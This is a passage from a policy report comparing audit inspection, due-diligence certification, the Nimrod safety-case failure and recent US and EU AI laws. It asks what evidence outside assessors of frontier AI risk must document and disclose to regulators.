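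These rules have not stopped all tampering. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016) describes a PCAOB alert that year about auditors who improperly altered files in connection with inspections. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, then revised the working papers for those audits. Inspectors therefore have to keep their selections secret, and closed files need a reliable record of every change.

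### Checking another expert's work

Auditors rely on experts too, for instance to value a mine or estimate the cost of a pension scheme. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers specialists the auditor hires from outside. Before the work starts, the auditor should look into the specialist's qualifications, experience and reputation, and any ties to the company under audit. The two then agree and document who will test the data, who will evaluate the important assumptions and who will choose the methods. The specialist must deliver a report describing the work, the results and the conclusions, and the auditor compares it with the other evidence.

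An auditor ordinarily needs to do more work if the specialist's report has restrictions or disclaimers that limit how the auditor can use it, if the methods are inappropriate, or if the specialist lacks a reasonable basis for the data or assumptions. An auditor who received the biosecurity letter could not judge the methods, because the letter does not describe them in enough detail.

The standard also calls for more evidence the less objective a specialist is. If a specialist has a relationship with the company that affects their objectivity, the auditor should examine the data, assumptions and methods more closely or hire someone else. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) explains that different rules apply when the audited company hired the specialist. An auditor should also apply those rules to its own specialist if that person's objectivity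 is low. An AI regulator could use the same sliding scale, asking for every transcript from a firm that depends on the developer's fees and for a sample from a university team with no such ties.

### The international report

ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information, requires the report to include more of the basis for its conclusion. Accountants use the standard to check, for example, a company's statements about its carbon emissions. The report must identify what the practitioner examined and the criteria for judging it, mention any significant inherent limitations, and summarize the work behind the conclusion.

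The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to state a positive conclusion, for example, that the emissions figures are properly prepared. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material error, and must state in the report that the work was less extensive and the assurance substantially lower. The practitioner must also keep a file that an experienced outsider could follow, much as under AS 1215.

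A biosecurity firm reporting in this form would have to state the criteria for "meaningful" help and summarize its trial, though it could leave out the individual scores. A regulator would learn whether the firm had set out to establish that the model was safe or had merely failed to notice a danger. The two-page letter leaves this unclear.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. It reviews part of the file for each audit it selects. Part I.A of its public report contains the most serious findings, which concern audits where the firm signed its opinion without sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with such a finding at the six largest firms.

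| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms the PCAOB inspected, the deficiency rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). These rates are high for a profession with detailed rules and regular inspections, but they overstate how common deficiencies are because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky. In the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), all three deficient audits came from risk-based selections, and none from the 12 chosen at random.

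PCAOB inspectors found two faults in Deloitte's audit of a consumer goods company, "Issuer A". The auditors had not identified and tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that some business units used to record revenue. They had also used too small a sample in some of their tests of one unit's revenue. Neither fault would have been apparent to an investor reading the published opinion.

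A deficiency of this kind does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB often cannot tell whether they were, because it has only the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures, without direct access to the company's managers or books. Its inspectors can establish that an opinion lacked support, as the patent judges did with Jones's declaration in *Xerox*, but they may be unable to tell whether it was correct. An AI inspector with access to the model as well as the file could also repeat part of the test.

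### A sudden improvement

The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. The firms credit their own efforts, and EY points to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia's CLS Blue Sky Blog, is more sceptical. It puts the odds of such a large fall occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

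The statistic makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the cause could be better audits or easier inspections. The PCAOB warns that the mix of audits it inspects changes from year to year, so its results are not necessarily comparable over time. The post's author suspects that the PCAOB's new board may have removed findings that its staff had proposed. Firms receive a draft report and have 30 days to contest it in confidence. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May 2026, but EY's was dated 22 July, which might reflect a dispute. The author admits that this is speculation.

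The public cannot settle the matter, because the law makes the PCAOB keep the drafts and the firms' objections confidential. The firms may tell their clients' audit committees what changed, however, and the author thinks Congress could demand an answer too. Inspection moves the problem of trust from the expert to the inspector, so an AI safety inspector that reads assessors' files in confidence should at least publish how many findings it dropped after an assessor or developer objected, which would reveal no dangerous data.

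### Loan reviews after the crash of 2008

Another American rule, for investments backed by loans, requires the assessor to describe its work publicly. Before 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid credit-rating agencies to grade them. Many of the securities received AAA, the highest grade, and later suffered heavy losses. Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the agencies had little choice but to be generous, because a bank that disliked a rating would take its business to a more compliant competitor.

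Banks also hired due-diligence firms to check samples of the loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 on one of the largest, Clayton Holdings. Clayton had reviewed about 911,000 loans in the 18 months to June 2007 and found that 28% did not meet the required standards. Its clients accepted 39% of those loans anyway, or about 11% of all the loans it had reviewed. Investors who relied on the rating generally did not see these results and had no right to them.

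Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A due-diligence firm that reviews the assets behind a rated security must now certify its work in writing to any rating agency whose rating relates to that work. The firm must certify that it thoroughly reviewed the data and documents needed for an accurate rating, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cadwalader discusses Third-Party Due Diligence Reports for Asset-Backed Securities* (2014).

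The firm certifies this on the SEC's *Form ABS Due Diligence-15E*, which an authorized person must sign. The firm must describe the scope and manner of its review in enough detail for a reader to understand the steps it took, including the type of assets, the sample size and how it chose that size. It must also summarize its findings and conclusions. The law firm Chapman and Cutler (2014) notes that the rating agency must disclose any certification it receives. Before the rules took effect in June 2015, investors got a few paragraphs in a rating report, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Due Diligence Providers for MBS and ABS Prepare for Increased Transparency, Liability* (2015).

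A companion rule requires the company that issues the security and the bank that sells it to publish the findings and conclusions of any third-party due-diligence report they obtained, even if the offering is private. The word "any" matters most for AI, because under a similar rule a developer that hired two biosecurity firms would have to disclose an unfavourable report as well as a favourable one.

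The biosecurity firm could complete most of the form, including the results for each group, while keeping the laboratory tasks confidential. But readers could not use the form to check whether the tasks were suitable, and the party that wants a good result would still choose and pay the reviewer.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The safety case for a British military aircraft shows the risk of relying on a signature. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling from another aircraft. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during the refuelling and collected in a bay low in the fuselage, next to a pipe carrying very hot air. The bay had no automatic fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

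The aircraft had entered service in 1969 with the hot pipe already fitted. Engineers added another hot-air system around 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment around 1989, and each change added to the danger. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have alerted those responsible.

By then the aircraft was supposed to have a safety case. Regulations of September 2002 required one for military aircraft, to find and control potentially catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team was responsible for the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

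Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot pipe, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems had only vaguely recommended further work.

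At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the work properly. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting and later endorsed the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team also signed it off. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that they signed it "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

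The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems apologized and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures.

### Which duty would have exposed H73

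A general right to the working papers would probably have achieved little. BAE Systems had already delivered its reports, and the two organizations that were supposed to check them did not read them properly.

A short list of unresolved issues would have been more useful. AS 1215 requires auditors to identify every significant finding or issue in a single completion document, with references to the supporting papers. If BAE Systems had been required to present such a document at the handover, it would have had to list H73 as open and unclassified or lie in writing. Everyone at the handover would also have seen that a large share of the other hazards were open and unclassified.

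QinetiQ's endorsement would have failed an even simpler requirement, that an adviser list the documents it has examined. QinetiQ could not honestly have listed any of the reports it was endorsing. This requirement suits AI particularly well because meeting it discloses nothing dangerous. An assessor who may not publish any test questions can still state that it read 400 of 2,000 transcripts, or only the developer's summary.

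Neither duty would have prevented the team's later mistake over H73, when it was handling the hazard directly but judged a catastrophic risk to be tolerable. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as paperwork. A developer whose earlier models have caused no disaster could easily make the same assumption about its next one.

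Better disclosure would not have fixed the organization around the aircraft either. The Nimrod Review describes how years of cuts and reorganization at the ministry, including a target to reduce output costs by 20% in five years, drew attention away from safety. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing the safety case, and few knew it existed. They might have recognized a hazard the consultants had missed, but a rule about the consultants' files would not have brought them into the work.

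### Short documents and full files

Haddon-Cave's remedy seems at first to conflict with the auditors' remedy, AS 1215, which requires extensive documentation. He wanted safety cases to be succinct, "document-lite" and written in-house, and complained that consultants produced thick reports to justify their invoices. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to stop their authors from assuming that the system was safe.

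The two are easier to reconcile if the argument and the file are separate. In the 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen, who investigated the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999. Cullen thought it enough for a safety case to identify the methods used and "where the details can be found". A regulator could then read a short argument and open the file behind any step it doubted. A developer's own engineers, who know the system, can still write the safety case while outsiders test its claims.

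Cullen's inquiry also heard that safety auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening on the railway. An inspector of working papers might make the same mistake, confirming that the biosecurity firm documented every step of its trial without asking whether the tasks resembled what a real attacker would have to do.

### What inspection depends on

An inspection system for AI would need retention duties that cover the tested model as well as documents. Test transcripts record only how the model answered particular questions, and an inspector may want to ask others. The developer would have to preserve the tested version, with its settings and safeguards, for as long as the assessor keeps the file. Their contract should also bar the developer from demanding that the assessor destroy its data when the work ends.

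The inspector needs enough skill to recognize a bad test and enough money to look for one. For biological risks, it needs scientists with security clearance. The PCAOB pays for its work mainly through a fee on public companies and brokers. Canadian Accountant reports that the fee was reduced by 18.4% to $306 million, that the budget was cut by 9%, and that the PCAOB lost about 5% of its staff. An inspector of AI safety evidence would have far fewer assessors to supervise, so it could probably read every file on the most dangerous capabilities instead of a sample.

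Speed would be a harder problem. The 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of financial years that ended in 2024, and the PCAOB published the results in August 2026. On that schedule, developers would have replaced many AI models before an inspector reported on them. Inspection after release can still improve an assessor's later work, but if a model might help somebody build a weapon, someone has to read the file before the release.

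Finally, assessors need to face penalties when their working papers do not support the conclusions they signed. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, while penalties in auditing cases fell from about $35.5 million to $17.6 million. Fines can be small compared with the harm. Scholl cites the $745,000 paid by an accounting firm that had worked for the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and adds that governments have avoided destroying large audit firms because so few remain. AI regulators could face the same problem with biosecurity specialists, since barring one firm might leave nobody qualified to do the tests.

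The PCAOB has a sanction that avoids this problem. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them satisfactorily by then. It published its criticisms of one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). An AI inspector could give the biosecurity firm a similar deadline to fix its methods, as long as the developer could not rely on the firm's letter in the meantime.

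## What AI laws require assessors to show

No AI law yet gives an inspector the routine access to assessors' working papers that the PCAOB has. Most AI laws regulate the developer and impose few duties on its outside experts. Two American state laws from 2026 go further. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and California will regulate the contents of AI auditors' reports by 2029. Since August 2026, European Union officials have been able to demand documents from a developer and test its model themselves.

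None of these laws has an equivalent of 37 CFR 42.65, the patent rule that gives unexplained expert testimony little or no weight. An assessor who leaves out the basis for a conclusion may breach a disclosure duty, but the official who reads the conclusion gets no instruction on how much to discount it.

| Instrument | Status | What someone must show | Who receives it | What may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
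| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Auditor's findings, methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | Developer in full; state and public with redactions | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry by 2029 | Results, documentation of their basis, and gaps in evidence and access | The audited company | No redaction clause for the report; trade secrets in the auditor's filed procedure |
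| California SB 813 | Enacted; voluntary; criteria by 2028 | Summaries of a designated assessor's methods | State agency and legislature | Much the same as in Illinois |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer's summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' involvement | Public | Much the same as in Illinois |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, further information and access to the model, on request | European Commission | The Commission must protect trade secrets that it receives |
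| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Test methods, scoring, sample outputs and outside evaluators' reports | The Commission's AI Office | Only what national security laws require |

### What an Illinois auditor certifies

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it in July 2026. Its audit duty covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

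Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by reference to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer must also follow the framework, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. The auditor examines whether the developer has done these things, and its report must contain:

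1. whether the developer has substantially complied;
2. any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls;
4. the names of the people involved in the audit;
5. any conflicts of interest, and the auditor's procedures for managing them;
6. the methodology of the audit and "the nature of the information reviewed";
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

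The sixth item is the closest the Act comes to requiring the basis of the auditor's conclusion, but how much it requires depends on how the word "nature" is read. The PCAOB's rules require a financial auditor to identify the particular invoices it checked. An Illinois auditor that had read 40 of 2,000 test transcripts could plausibly comply by writing that it had reviewed a selection of transcripts. The item would still make it harder for an auditor to endorse reports it had not read, as QinetiQ did with the Nimrod safety case.

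Auditors must also work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This could eventually require more detail, but it is not yet clear which standards apply to frontier AI. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognized industry standards only to the extent that appropriate ones are available.

The Illinois audit resembles the auditor's statement in the invented safety case, which attests that the developer followed its own testing procedure. It is a much weaker check on the biosecurity letter. The developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so the auditor could check that the developer hired the firm as promised. The auditor could also ask for the tasks, scores and exclusions if it thought them reasonably necessary for the audit. But the Act does not require the auditor to judge the trial's quality.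 A developer that promised to commission a trial from an outside firm would keep that promise by commissioning one, even if the tasks were too hard for anybody to complete.

The Act places no disclosure duties on the biosecurity firm. The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" no later than the model's release. One sentence reporting that an outside firm ran a trial and found that the model gave no meaningful help might be enough. The summaries must be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine still can't check a result without the data.

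The ban on misleading statements may be more useful. If the developer published only the favourable conclusion, knowing that the firm had excluded two successful novices, the Attorney General could argue that the summary was materially misleading. The developer could reply that it acted in good faith and that its statement was reasonable in the circumstances, which the Act accepts as a defence.

### Access without notes

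An Illinois auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. As written, this is a strong right, because the developer can't show the auditor only the public version.

However, the developer may impose security measures to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may restrict "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials".

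Such restrictions are easy to justify for a list of dangerous laboratory tasks. But an auditor who may not take notes cannot keep proper working papers, and may have only memory to go on if somebody questions the report two years later. The Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but does not require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. Accountants' own standards would normally require a file, and the Act does not specify what an auditor should do when those standards conflict with the developer's ban on notes. Developers could reduce the conflict by letting auditors write freely and store their notes in a secure room on site.

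### The copy that reaches the state

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. Both offices can also request access to the report, but the Act describes this access as "with redactions". The law firm McDermott's summary, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, also describes the state's copy as redacted.

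Another clause exempts from public-records requests any unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that the state holds. The drafters evidently thought officials might obtain these documents, but they did not require anyone to hand them over. The Attorney General could presumably seek them in a lawsuit, after finding grounds to bring one.

The exemption also weakens the case for redacting the state's copy, because it already prevents competitors from obtaining a developer's secrets through a records request. A better argument for redaction is that hackers might steal weapons-related details from a state office. That risk justifies removing a small amount of very dangerous material, or showing it to officials on the developer's premises, but not keeping ordinary trade secrets from the officials who enforce the law.

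The developer, not the auditor, makes the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the removed information for five years. The auditor has no formal chance to object. If a developer removed the auditor's criticism of its test design and labelled it a trade secret, the Attorney General would see only that something had been removed as a trade secret.

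New York's legislature chose a different rule for a similar document when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have let state officials obtain a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. It would also have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. The legislature needed only a few lines to write both duties. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating amendments that moved it closer to California's SB 53.

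### Penalties for developers, none for auditors

An Illinois developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a compliant document or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. The Act's large developers all have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue, and the publicity from a bad report may well worry them more.

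The penalty for violating the audit rules applies only to developers. An auditor who signed a favourable report after a careless review would face no fine under the Act, although laws against fraud or negligence might apply. An unfavourable report does not stop the developer from releasing or selling the model. Because the audit is annual, a model could be released and replaced between reports.

Later events could show that an auditor was wrong. Illinois requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it happened. New York sets the same deadline, while California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But the Illinois Act does not require the developer to tell its auditor about the incident or the auditor to reconsider its report. By contrast, an expert witness in an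 English civil case must tell the parties about any material change of mind.

A future federal law could replace some of these duties. Illinois will let a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. Among other conditions, it must include independent audit requirements that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If a federal audit required less evidence but produced a fuller public report, the agency would have to decide whether it was equivalent.

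### California's duty to document the basis

California's AB 1405 takes the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors without requiring any company to have an audit. Lawmakers had considered several audit mandates, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, reported that California had enacted none of them.

California's AB 1405 became Chapter 178 of the state's laws on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit".

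A registered auditor's report must include the auditor's findings and any documents "necessary to demonstrate the basis" for them. This duty is much stronger than Illinois's requirement to describe the information reviewed, because a conclusion without supporting documents would not satisfy it. The auditor must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in "the evidence, information, systems, or access" available to it.

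The second requirement would suit AI even where an assessor cannot reveal its data. Suppose a developer let an auditor see the summaries of its safety tests but not the transcripts. The auditor would have to disclose that gap rather than issue a clean report and let readers assume it had read everything. A regulator who later obtained the report could then judge how serious the gap was.

But the law requires the auditor to give this report only to the audited company, and it doesn't require the company to publish the report or send it to the state. A developer could therefore commission an audit, receive a report that severely criticises its safety controls, and keep it private. If the report was favourable, the developer could quote the conclusion without the documentation. SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a sufficiently selective quotation,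 but someone would first have to find out what the rest of the report contained.

The auditor must keep the report and the documents behind it for at least ten years. When the agency receives a complaint about an auditor, it may obtain the information reasonably necessary to decide whether the auditor broke the law. That information could include the working papers, but the agency can use this power only in response to a complaint about the auditor. It can then remove the auditor from the registry, after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, and refer the case to the Attorney General. Unlike the PCAOB, the agency does not routinely inspect auditors, and AB 1405 gives it no power to demand the file just because it is worried about the model.

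The definition of a covered AI audit also excludes much of the evidence in a safety case. It covers only audits of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include an auditor who checked whether a developer had followed the testing procedure in its SB 53 framework, but probably not the biosecurity firm, because it tested what novices could do with the model and not the developer's controls. If so, the strongest American duty to document the basis of an expert's result would not apply to the expert whose result matters most in the example.

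### Licensed accountants

AB 1405 has a separate rule for licensed accountants and their firms, who are "deemed to satisfy" the list of required contents if their report "addresses the subject matter required by this chapter" and they follow their profession's standards, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

The scope of this exemption is unclear. If "subject matter" includes every item on the list, accountants still have to document the basis of their results and disclose gaps in their evidence, and the exemption achieves very little. This suggests that the legislature meant a broader exemption, under which an accountant could discuss the required topics in a short opinion and keep the evidence in a confidential file, as accountants usually do. The agency can adopt regulations under the law and could use them to settle the question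 before 2029.

The exemption does not cover record keeping. An accountant must keep the documentation behind the results for ten years, like other registered auditors, so the evidence should exist even if it is not in the report. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

Accountants' standards are far more developed than anything written for AI auditors and already require proper documentation, which is a reasonable argument for relying on them. However, they cover how to gather and record evidence, not how to recognize a badly designed test of a dangerous capability. AB 1405 separately requires an audit team to have the necessary specialized expertise, but it deems accountants to meet that requirement if they comply with their professional standards.

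### How the drafts changed

The duty to document results became stronger as AB 1405 moved through the legislature. An early version, described by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, required the audit report to contain results and recommendations but not to document their basis. The version summarized in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* required that documentation, and a later version also required disclosure of gaps in evidence and access.

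Lawmakers weakened the requirement that auditors explain their methods in advance. A draft reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025) would have required each auditor to file a standard operating procedure describing its protocols "in sufficient detail to enable a third party to assess" whether its audits followed recognized standards. The auditor would also have had to supply documents substantiating any claims about the protocols' accuracy, reliability or validity.

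Under the enacted law, the procedure has to contain only references to the standards the auditor applies and "a description of the basis" for its claims about accuracy. The auditor may redact trade secrets. A firm that could once have been asked to prove that its test for dangerous biological knowledge worked can now write that the test is based on consultation with experienced biologists, without explaining why those biologists thought the method was sound.

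Auditors had a legitimate reason to resist the original wording, because a detailed public protocol can help competitors copy a test and developers train their models to pass it. That is a reason to let the agency read the protocol in confidence, but the final law removed much of the detail from both the agency's copy and the public one.

The enacted law omits two other clauses from the draft in AGORA. One prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The other required them to keep clients' information confidential, except in response to official inquiries from state and federal regulators. Without this general duty and its exception, the contract between the auditor and the developer will usually determine what the auditor may tell a regulator voluntarily. The law does protect an auditor's employees who have reasonable cause to think that their firm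 is breaking its rules and report this to the Attorney General or the agency.

### Designated assessors under SB 813

California enacted a companion law, SB 813, on the same day. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a voluntary framework in which the state will designate auditors with proven expertise in AI risk as "independent verification organizations" and developers can choose whether to hire one.

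CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 2028 to write the application requirements. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, with any documents the agency needs to verify the application. This requirement partly makes up for the weaker protocol clause in AB 1405, at least for auditors who want the designation. Each designated organization then reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance. It may redact trade secrets and security-related details, but must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

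These annual reports cover the assessor in general. SB 813 does not require the assessor to file the results of a particular assessment or the data behind them. However, the agency's procedures for suspending an assessor must take into account material misrepresentations in audit reports and failures to keep adequate documentation.

SB 813 is the only American law discussed here that addresses how an audit counts as evidence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Earlier versions would have protected developers far more. At first, certification by a state-approved private body would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. A later version would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the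 injured person proved otherwise.

The change matters for disclosure because a strong presumption would have given the assessor's conclusion great legal weight regardless of what supported it. An injured person might have had to disprove a certificate when only the developer and the assessor held the test data. The enacted clause lets the court examine the basis for an audit, but it does not reduce the weight of an audit that states no basis. A court would have to use the ordinary rules on experts to do that.

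### SB 53 and the evidence behind a framework

The older California law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the involvement of third-party evaluators. The California Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Illinois took much of its law's text from SB 53, uses nearly the same wording for these reports, and allows the same kinds of redaction.

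The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argues that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The law's reporting duties require too little detail to provide much of that evidence about expert opinions. A developer can comply by summarizing what the biosecurity firm concluded, and the law doesn't require the firm to explain its reasoning. California added rules for auditors in 2026, but officials may never read the resulting reports, however well documented, as long as audits are voluntary and the reports are private.

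New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and reports from developers. Skadden describes Illinois as the first state to mandate independent audits, which implies that New York does not.

### The EU's power to ask

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request a general-purpose model's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the developer is complying, even if the developer has not published it. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation must describe the evaluation methods and results in detail. The request must state its purpose and legal basis and set a deadline.

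If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The developer may have to provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

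If a developer sent the Commission the biosecurity letter, the Commission could ask for the tasks, the scores in each group and the reasons for the exclusions. If the developer replied that only the firm had the data, the Commission could not use Article 91 to demand it directly from the firm, because that article applies to developers. The Commission could still have its own experts test the model, but a new trial with human volunteers would take much longer than reading the results of the old one.

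A developer that refuses a request, or answers it with incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, so a developer cannot argue that giving data to officials makes them public.

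The Commission gained these enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The powers are discretionary, so a weak letter could go unchallenged if nobody at the Commission had the time or expertise to question it. But European officials who doubt a letter can pursue those doubts without first finding grounds for a lawsuit, unlike officials in Illinois.

### What the EU code asks developers to report

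The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills in much of the detail. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here.

Under that chapter, a developer gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model with systemic risk. The report has to explain how the developer evaluated the model, including which tests and tasks it used, how it scored them and how it tried to bring out the model's full abilities. Where relevant, it also compares the model's scores with those of people. The possible evaluations under the code include human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A developer who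 relied on the biosecurity trial would therefore have to describe it in much more detail than the two-page letter does.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that the AI Office can interpret the results for itself. Five samples can reveal that a test was badly designed, for example because the questions had little to do with weapons, but they are of little use for finding rare failures. If 20 of a model's 1,000 answers contained dangerous help, five random samples would have only about a 10% chance of including one. With 150 samples, the chance would be about 96%. The code allows for this by letting the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples.

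Developers must normally also involve qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In their report to the AI Office, developers must explain their choice of evaluators, describe the access and resources the evaluators received, and include any available reports the evaluators wrote.

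The word "any" covers unfavourable reports too, as in the American rule on loan reviews. But the duty applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract might exclude a report. The code does not specify what the evaluator's own report must contain, so the biosecurity firm could submit its two pages and the AI Office would depend on the developer's description for the rest.

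A signatory may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. It has to publish a summary, with sensitive material removed, only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. In Illinois, by contrast, the public and the state receive the same redacted report. The European arrangement gives officials much more information and the public less, so outsiders have little chance of noticing what officials missed.

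The code requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin must allow for uncertainty in their assessments. An evaluation with missing data should lead to a larger margin, but the code sets no fixed discount for an unexplained conclusion. The developer makes that judgement, and the AI Office can only challenge it afterwards.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's proposal

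The US federal government has so far relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Because the accord is voluntary, a company would face no legal penalty under it if its auditor signed only a one-page opinion. How much the auditors have to explain will depend largely on their contracts with the companies.

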